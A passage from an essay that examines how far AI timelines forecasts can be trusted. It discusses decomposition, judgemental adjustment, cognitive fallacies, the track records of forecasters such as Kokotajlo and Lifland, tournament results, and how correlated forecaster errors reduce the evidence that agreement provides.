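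The errors in the parts should also be fairly independent. If two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Suppose a direct guess is typically within a factor of 10 of the truth, and a forecaster could instead multiply four parts, each typically within a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, the product is typically within a factor of 3^√4, or 9, slightly better than the direct guess. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the exponent rises from 2 to about 3.5, and the typical factor to 48. Someone who is too optimistic about one part of AI research may well be too optimistic about the others, so correlated errors are a serious problem for timelines models, although they do less damage when a model adds delays than when it multiplies factors.

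Decomposition helped most with numbers that people find hard to picture, such as four billion bushels, but people can easily picture the difference between 2030 and 2040. It is also doubtful that the parts of a timelines forecast are easier to estimate than the date. The growth of computing power probably is, but how many months AI will need before it can work from a vague description seems no easier.

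MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing how much people disagree when they guess directly with how much they disagree when they work from parts. In April 2025, the medians that Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch got from the benchmarks-and-gaps model ranged from 2027 to 2032, and their all-things-considered medians ranged from 2028 to 2033. Both ranges span five years, so working from parts brought the forecasters no closer together. But three forecasts are a very small sample, and the all-things-considered medians weren't direct guesses, because the forecasters had already worked through the parts.

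Decomposition didn't make people much better at judging their own accuracy, either. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For those who estimated the parts, the figures were 33% and 9%. A forecaster can therefore consider a long list of inputs carefully and still be almost as overconfident as someone who guesses directly. But the participants in Oregon had no data and little reason to research the questions, so a forecaster who spends months on each part may do better.

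### Adjusting a forecast by judgement

Lifland's models gave dates of 2027 and 2028, and he adjusted his forecast to 2030. Companies make such adjustments to sales forecasts every month and soon learn whether they helped. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could adjust a statistical program's predictions. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm, and downward adjustments helped more than upward ones.

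Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the planners at a food company changed 91% of the program's forecasts. Many changes were tiny, as if the planners wanted to show that they were doing their job. Large changes were riskier for the planners because senior managers would notice if they went wrong, so the planners usually had a good reason for them, such as news of a coming promotion. Across the three non-retail companies, the changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. If the planners had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

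Their upward changes tended to be too optimistic. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier analysis of the same companies by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, found that larger upward changes at the three manufacturers went in the right direction 74% of the time and smaller ones 55%. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Upward changes increased the mean percentage error from 29% to 40%, while downward changes reduced it from 47% to 27%. The mean percentage error exaggerates this contrast, because a forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can. Upward changes did slightly reduce the median error.

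More recent evidence is less favourable to judgement. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the program lacked, and thought planners often reacted to irrelevant cues.

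The lesson about reasons applies to AI better than the lesson about direction. It isn't clear whether a later date for a superhuman coder corresponds to a downward change in sales, and no AI forecaster has seen the results of hundreds of earlier adjustments. But readers can ask whether an adjustment responds to something specific that the model leaves out. Lifland made his adjustment partly to account for specific missing factors and partly as a general allowance for the model being wrong. Correcting the time horizon model later moved its median to November 2029, close to the date he had already chosen. In that instance he had allowed for faults in his model before they were corrected, although this doesn't show that his date of 2030 is right.

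At the fourth company, a national retailer, upward changes appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were estimating how much stock would cover almost any level of demand, rather than the most likely sales, but called both numbers "forecasts". Newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with a later model's output from a single run.

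### Experts and trends in technology

Research on technology costs is closer to AI forecasting, because the forecasts cover years and the technologies keep improving. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' estimates with two kinds of extrapolation for six energy technologies. They checked the forecasts each method would have given in various past years against actual costs in 2019.

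One method used Moore's law, in the general sense that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total past production doubles:

cost = C0 × (Q / Q0)^(−w)

Here Q is total production so far, and C0 and Q0 are the cost and total production at the start. If production grows exponentially at a rate g, then Q = Q0 × e^(gt), and the cost becomes C0 × e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. We can't tell the two laws apart from past data while production grows steadily, but their forecasts diverge if its growth slows. METR plots ability against time, as in Moore's law, while the AI Futures Model relates ability to effective compute, much as Wright's law relates cost to production.

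Both kinds of extrapolation did better than the experts, with medians closer to the actual costs and ranges that contained those costs much more often. The experts' ranges for 2030 costs were also generally narrower. But nearly all the forecasts, by experts and by extrapolation, underestimated progress. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes the researchers' warning that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. All six technologies benefited from the same climate policies, so they aren't six independent tests.

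Expert judgement and trend extrapolation can both be badly wrong, as forecasts of wind power costs show. Experts surveyed in 2015 by Berkeley Lab, an American research institute, underestimated how far costs would fall by 2019 and 2020, even in the low estimates to which they gave a 10% chance. Extending the long-run trend would also have underestimated progress, because over the last five years of that period costs fell by an estimated 35% to 46% with each doubling of onshore capacity, two to four times the long-run rate.

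Experts can still be useful if researchers ask them the right question. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They used data on older technologies to convert the answers into rates of cost reduction. For wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This suggests that a model can combine judgement and data well when experts judge something they can observe and past cases connect it to the outcome. Experts can judge which tasks AI does badly, but forecasters have no collection of past cases they can use to convert those judgements into a timeline in months.

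The structure that connects a trend to a forecast also needs checking. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that several reasonable models can give very different future costs from the same learning rate. The models differ, for example, in whether experience in one region lowers costs in another. titotal's two curves through METR's data showed the same problem.

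The energy results support starting with a measured trend rather than asking experts for a date, and using a wider range than either method suggests. They are less useful for predicting when a trend in AI will lead to a particular milestone, because people can measure the cost of electricity directly, whereas a forecaster has to decide what time horizon counts as an Automated Coder. Nearly all the energy forecasts were too pessimistic, but this is weak evidence that AI forecasts are too, because the energy forecasts were wrong for a specific reason, widespread policy support, that may have no equivalent in AI.

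### When detail makes a story convincing

At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the suspension and adds an invasion. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, compared with 0.14% for suspension alone.

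Tversky and Kahneman, who published the experiment in 1983, called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to imagine. No analyst contradicted herself, because nobody answered both questions. People make the error less often when they can compare the two descriptions. The added detail may also have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. In that case the second group was right to take it into account, but should still have judged a suspension alone to be at least as likely as an invasion and a suspension together.

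The political scientist Philip Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. The experts gave each future a higher probability as they imagined in more detail how it might come about, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among the flexible, eclectic thinkers whose ordinary forecasts had been the most accurate, perhaps because they could easily imagine how almost anything might happen.

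A reader of *AI 2027* may learn of a route to superintelligence that she hadn't considered, such as AI speeding up the research that produces its successors. She can then reasonably raise her probability for superintelligence by that route at any date. Vivid companies and characters may also lead her to raise it, but they are a weaker reason to do so. Equations can have a similar effect. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment by Kimmo Eriksson in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of research summaries higher when one sentence contained an irrelevant equation. A model's mathematics may likewise persuade readers who never check whether it affects the result.

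### When many steps make an outcome look impossible

Dividing an outcome into many stages can also make it seem much too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, uses this forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. He argues that almost anything, including things that have already happened, can look improbable if someone divides it into enough stages.

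Yudkowsky gives three reasons. People forget that success at one stage should raise their estimate for the next. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, even when that is warranted. And they overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip some of the stages.

A small calculation shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, and a 50% chance that he is weak, with a 10% chance at each. Before the contest begins, his chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But his true chance of surviving all six is

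0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%

Passing the first stage is strong evidence that he is a strong candidate, so his chance of passing the second stage is 82%, the third 89%, and each later stage about 90%. A forecaster who multiplied these numbers would get the right answer.

Multiplying probabilities is valid as long as each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Many outcomes do require several unlikely things to happen, and calling an argument a multiple stage fallacy doesn't show which of its numbers is too low. Silver's forecast is also a poor test, because Yudkowsky could choose it after Trump had won. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, and people soon forget the many outsiders who failed at an early stage. To show that such forecasts are usually too low, someone would have to compare a large number of them with the results.

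A forecaster can check her estimate by breaking the opposite outcome into steps too. For an Automated Coder not to arrive before 2040, the present trend may have to slow, new training methods fall short, and companies stop increasing their computing power. If multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives her 5% for arrival before 2040 and 5% for no arrival by then, the two add up to 10% instead of 100%, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

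A similar mistake is possible in timelines models, although they add delays instead of multiplying probabilities. Each gap on the list can only add time, so a longer list tends to give a later date, even if AI will overcome several gaps at once. The benchmarks-and-gaps model partly corrects for this with its correlation of 0.7. If the six gaps were independent, all of them would be shorter than their medians in only 1.6% of runs, but with that correlation between every pair, the figure is about 22%. The model still assumes that AI closes the gaps one after another, so its dates could be too late even if every estimate is right.

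## How much should the forecasters' skill count?

A reader who trusts none of a model's equations can still learn something from the fact that skilled forecasters believe the result. Thane Ruthenis took roughly this position in the LessWrong discussion of titotal's critique in June 2025. Ruthenis suspected that the authors had tuned the free inputs to support their existing intuitions. If small changes to the inputs change a curve a lot, and the authors pick the inputs that feel right, Ruthenis thought they might as well draw the graph by hand. Ruthenis updated only on the fact that these particular people had these intuitions, but gave it more than trivial weight.

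Lifland mostly agreed that this was a different kind of evidence from a straightforward extrapolation. He had tried not to fit the inputs to his beliefs, but thought he had probably done so somewhat, and he accepted that so many free inputs were a reason for distrust. But he thought the equations had contributed something, because working on the model had changed both his dates and Kokotajlo's. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning about the guesswork because he feared many readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered quite informative.

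Habryka gave a third account in the same thread. He thought the team had started with general arguments that AI might soon matter a great deal, written scenarios that seemed to follow from them, and then checked that the scenarios didn't break sharply with existing trends. On this account, the timelines model was one of these checks rather than the source of the team's worldview. Ruthenis replied that the check was easy to pass, because someone who can choose the function and its inputs can find a "trend" to fit almost any view. This is a strong reply, because passing a check is little evidence for a worldview if a false one would also have passed.

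On all three accounts much of the forecast's weight rests on the forecasters' judgement, so a reader needs some idea of how good that judgement is. Suppose a skilled forecaster would predict an early date 80% of the time if AI of this kind is close and 20% of the time if it isn't, while an unskilled one would predict an early date half the time in either case. If s is the probability that a forecaster is skilled, the likelihood ratio of her predicting an early date is

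(0.8s + 0.5(1 − s)) / (0.2s + 0.5(1 − s))

This is 4 if she is certainly skilled, but only about 1.9 if the reader gives her a 50% chance of being skilled. A good record matters because it raises s, the probability that she is skilled.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post, written before ChatGPT existed, that describes one way AI could develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The rise in AI propaganda that he had expected didn't happen. Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, since he was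 introducing a new scenario that he had helped to write.

A LessWrong user went through the post more systematically in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) and picked out 35 predictions for the first three years.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions were specific. He wrote that the largest training run up to 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations, and that models that year would not be much bigger than the previous year's. The grader thought his technical predictions were better than his social ones, and that he had been, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

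The grading was rough. It took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who is Kokotajlo's colleague. Some predictions were as vague as "The hype is building". The grader marked a prediction that the hype would fade in 2024 as wrong, while a commenter thought it was completely right. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has studied old long-range forecasts, reports that such imprecision often makes them hard to assess. Even so, the results in the table would be hard to explain as random guessing. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine in the first year to seven of 16 in the third, which is a reason to expect any scenario to be less accurate in its later years.

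What does this success imply about the next scenario? Thane Ruthenis (2025) asked Kokotajlo whether he had made unusually good predictions or fairly basic ones about a subject that almost nobody else was watching. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the 2021 post about right, so it surprised insiders less than it surprised everyone else. He also thought that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right things early and then extrapolate simply.

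He has a point, because choosing what to watch is part of the skill. But the advantage shrinks once thousands of people are watching the same thing, as they were by 2025. Kokotajlo himself called *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 post. The post extended ordinary growth in AI's abilities, and *AI 2027* does that for about two years before AI starts to transform AI research. His record is therefore good evidence about those two years and much weaker evidence about what follows. Even within those two years, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

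### Lifland's place on the leaderboard

Lifland's record is easier to measure, because he earned it on questions with fixed answers. Forecasting platforms usually score a yes-or-no question with the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to something that doesn't scores 0.81. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

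The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has now closed, ranked people by how their Brier scores compared with other people's. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people forecast on geopolitics, technology and policy, and the platform scored 298 questions. Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, a page by the forecasting team Lifland belonged to, lists him as first of all time in February 2024, when the platform was called INFER. He and two teammates also won its team competition in 2020 and 2021, and in 2021 they beat a group of professional forecasters by a wide margin. On Good Judgment Open, another site, his score was 0.23 against a median of 0.301. That is good but less exceptional, because eight of the 11 teammates with listed scores had beaten their own medians by a larger proportion.

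The top place on any leaderboard partly reflects luck. If 3,433 people had no differences in skill at all and their scores varied only by chance, the best of them would still finish about three and a half standard deviations above the average. Statisticians correct for this by shrinking the score:

expected skill = r × score

Both are distances from the average, and r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in skill. If half of the variation is luck, the leader is probably only half as far above the average as he appears. The correction matters most when people have answered few questions. On one RAND Forecasting Initiative leaderboard for AI questions, seven of the top ten forecasters had each answered just one question.

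Lifland's rank is better evidence than that, because he and his team did well in successive seasons and on several platforms, which is unlikely to be luck. He is almost certainly very good at estimating the probability of events over the following months. It is much less clear how much this helps him judge how many months AI will need before it can work from a vague description.

### Are good forecasters good at forecasting AI?

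In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters have top records in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI achieved.

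| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

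Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Each row favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of between two and four. The four ratios multiply to about 65, but this overstates the evidence because the questions aren't independent. All four results reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the combined evidence is probably closer in strength to that of a single row.

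Experts do not always predict their own field better than superforecasters do. In the same tournament, climate experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, again because they expected too much progress. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, which in these years happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

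Both groups of forecasters were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favored these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

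Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of a wider range of people with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and had published a case for AI matching people by 2030, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. He found that AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thought people would have done pretty well if they had read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months".

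Todd's own misses show how this happened. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He did better on time horizons, forecasting an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 when most forecasters expected three.

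AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted such progress, in July 2025. But when enough people make predictions, someone will usually have been right about any surprise. If each of 100 people has an independent 3% chance of making a striking prediction that comes true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. A reader who hears about Schmidt's prediction only after the event can't tell from this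 one success whether he had insight or was lucky.

Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and six years on it judged their forecasts "just right" overall. Todd's results come from a period when AI progress sped up, which makes whoever expected the fastest progress look like the best forecaster. In a slowdown, the ranking might reverse. His scoring is also informal and includes people whose statements are hard to interpret precisely.

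In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that can match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on its own for weeks. Some of its statements suggested a probability above 50%, others only a substantial chance. That autumn, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the probability at about 6% and proposed to call the prediction false if AI clearly lacked such abilities by July 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025, and Redwood thought this hadn't happened.

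The sceptic expected progress to be too slow in at least one respect. Redwood extended METR's trend and got an 80% time horizon of three hours at the end of 2026, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached that in May. Redwood still seems right to suggest that people who forecast powerful AI by a certain date should also say what they expect to see six or twelve months before it, and admit it when they miss. Readers could then start to judge them before the main date.

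### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

Even good scores on such near-term predictions may not show who is right about the later dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses 421 people's forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 1.1 on RE-Bench, where it was 1.13. But they badly underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

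People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 questions in its tournament and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

One explanation is that near-term questions don't test the main disagreement. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what a high score means for real work. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still have timelines decades apart. The timelines models also rely most on judgement at this step from the benchmark to the milestone.

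Few studies have directly tested forecasts that look decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, some of which looked 25 years ahead. Participants estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, how likely various borders were to change. The researchers counted participants as experts on a topic if it was central to their professional work.

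| Topic | Experts' average Brier score | Non-experts' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear experts were clearly better than the others. They even beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. The experts on borders had no advantage, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

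Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had little data. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 took part in 1997. They answered quickly, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear results depend on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the experts' lead would have grown, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

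The researchers had also chosen things that change slowly, to make them easier to forecast. AI is harder to forecast because it is changing fast and there is no set of similar cases to compare it with. The nuclear experts did better mainly because they could tell which countries were likely to change, and knowledge of particular weapons programmes may have helped them. People inside AI companies have a comparable advantage in forecasting the next few months, because they have seen models that the public hasn't, but this probably tells them little about the 2040s.

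### What the panels expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists.

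The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Headlines are likely to omit that assumption. Without it, an expert who holds both median views gives AGI only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and reaches 50% some time in the late 2050s.

The closest milestone to the panel's in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is TED-AI, which Lifland's April 2025 median put in 2031. The Automated Coder milestone isn't comparable, because it requires skill in only one kind of work. The panel's definition requires less than the ability of top experts, but adds a limit on cost and a vote. These additions might account for a few years of the gap between 2031 and the panel's dates. Most of the gap must be real disagreement between people who all have some claim to a reader's trust.

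The panel's near-term forecasts should make readers cautious about its long-term ones. In the same survey, the experts expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters expected 3.5. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed. But superforecasters no longer reliably predict slower progress than experts. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, and over the previous nine months they had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much. Readers who now move superforecasters' dates earlier to correct for past mistakes may be repeating a correction the superforecasters have already made.

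### Weighting forecasters by their results

One response to such disagreement is to weight people by their past performance. Tetlock, in a talk for the Long Now Foundation, said that giving extra weight to the best individuals was one of the important tricks in a forecasting tournament. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a formal method that engineers and scientists use for risks on which they have little data. An analyst using it tests people on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, before combining their views on the question of interest.

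For each seed question a forecaster gives three numbers: one that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, her median, and one that she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall into them with frequencies p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The analyst compares these with the frequencies s that she actually achieved:

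I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

I is zero if the two match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score, C, is the probability that a forecaster whose uncertainty is exactly right would do at least this badly by chance. With N seed questions, the analyst finds it by comparing 2NI with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The forecaster's weight is then

w = C × K

where K measures how narrow her ranges are, so that nobody can win by giving uselessly wide ones. Anyone whose C falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight at all.

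Suppose there are ten seed questions. The truth falls inside one forecaster's 90% ranges nine times, five times on one side of her median and four on the other, and she gets a C of 0.68. It falls inside a second forecaster's ranges only four times, with hits and misses each split evenly around his medians, and he gets 0.002. Unless his ranges are much more informative, her forecast gets hundreds of times as much weight as his. Overconfidence like his is common among people who forecast AI. When the security researcher Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges, their ranges on one question were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right.

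Ten questions are enough to expose gross overconfidence but not to rank good forecasters. Someone whose 90% ranges are exactly right still has a 7% chance of missing three or more times in ten. Finer comparisons need far more data. If two forecasters' true average Brier scores differ by δ, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of σ, the gap stands out clearly from chance only after about

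N = (2σ / δ)²

independent questions. With a δ of 0.03 and a σ of 0.2, that is almost 180. A platform such as RAND's can supply that many over several years. AI benchmarks can't, because they tend to rise together, and a hundred questions about them may contain only a few independent surprises.

Seed questions must also resemble the question that matters. Performance on questions about sales or elections shows whether a forecaster's ranges are too narrow in general, but not whether she understands what more it would take to get from a high benchmark score to an Automated Coder. Better seed questions would ask how much faster engineers will work next year, or which AI research tasks companies will stop giving to people. Few forecasters have answered many such questions, and measurements of the outcomes are still poor.

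An analyst also has to choose the seed questions before knowing the answers, because someone who picks them afterwards can make almost any timeline look like the view of the best forecasters. If the seed questions for 2025 and 2026 were about mathematics problems and company revenue, the people who expected the fastest progress would get most of the weight. Questions about national output and employment would make the weights much more even, because Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects by now. Anyone who had predicted an early upheaval would get less weight.

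## Is agreement among forecasters independent evidence?

Averaging several people's forecasts usually improves accuracy because some are too early and others too late, so their mistakes partly cancel. But forecasters who use the same data and read each other's work tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Ten forecasters who agree on a date may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

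Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, r. If a single forecast has an error variance of σ², the average of all n has an error variance of

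σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.5, the ten are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent forecasters. As the number of forecasters grows, that figure approaches 1/r, so even a million of them would count as no more than two.

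A correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors means that half of the variance in each person's error comes from a mistake they all share. Suppose each forecast's error has a standard deviation of ten years. The shared and private parts then have standard deviations of about seven years each, because their squares add up to the square of the total. Averaging ten forecasts shrinks the private part to about two years but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the average's error still has a standard deviation of about 7.4 years.

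| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters are worth | 10 are worth | 100 are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Variety among forecasters can matter more than their number. Two forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.2 provide as much evidence as 1.67 independent forecasters, which is more than any number of forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.8 can provide.

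Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at Time magazine forecast its advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and studies in sports, economics and medicine found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Some of this agreement may reflect accuracy, since experts who are correct also agree with each other.

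Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, came closer to measuring shared error. He recorded where the truth fell within each expert's range of uncertainty, using 40 expert panels that had answered 586 questions with known answers. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If we use that as a rough value for r, ten experts are worth about 2.2 independent ones.

Nobody can calculate r for AI timelines yet, because the forecasters' errors won't be known until the milestones arrive. Readers have to estimate it from how the forecasters reached their views.

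### Whom people defer to

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, suspected that people were treating each other's timelines as independent when everything they knew came from the same ten or so people. This would make them overconfident, because hearing one view many times makes it seem well established.

In October 2022, Clarke surveyed 91 readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, about whom they deferred to most on AI timelines. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had built a well-known timelines model at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy came next, also well ahead of the rest. Even these few weren't separate sources,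 since Clarke and a colleague put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together when they grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions.

The respondents were volunteers, and some who said they relied on their own views may have been embarrassed to admit they had none. The survey also can't show how much weight people gave to each source. Still, the results fit Clarke's suspicion that a large discussion can rest on the work of very few people.

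A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them AI would soon reach a certain milestone, because smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others, and eventually traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The forecast was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later, but all those people agreeing was roughly as much evidence as a single forecast.

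Clarke distinguished deferring to someone from accepting their argument after examining it, and another commenter thought people often confuse the two. Someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons may believe she is judging the reasons when she is trusting the speaker. This is a particular risk with a model that has 33 inputs, because few readers will check them all.

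### Three methods and one forecaster

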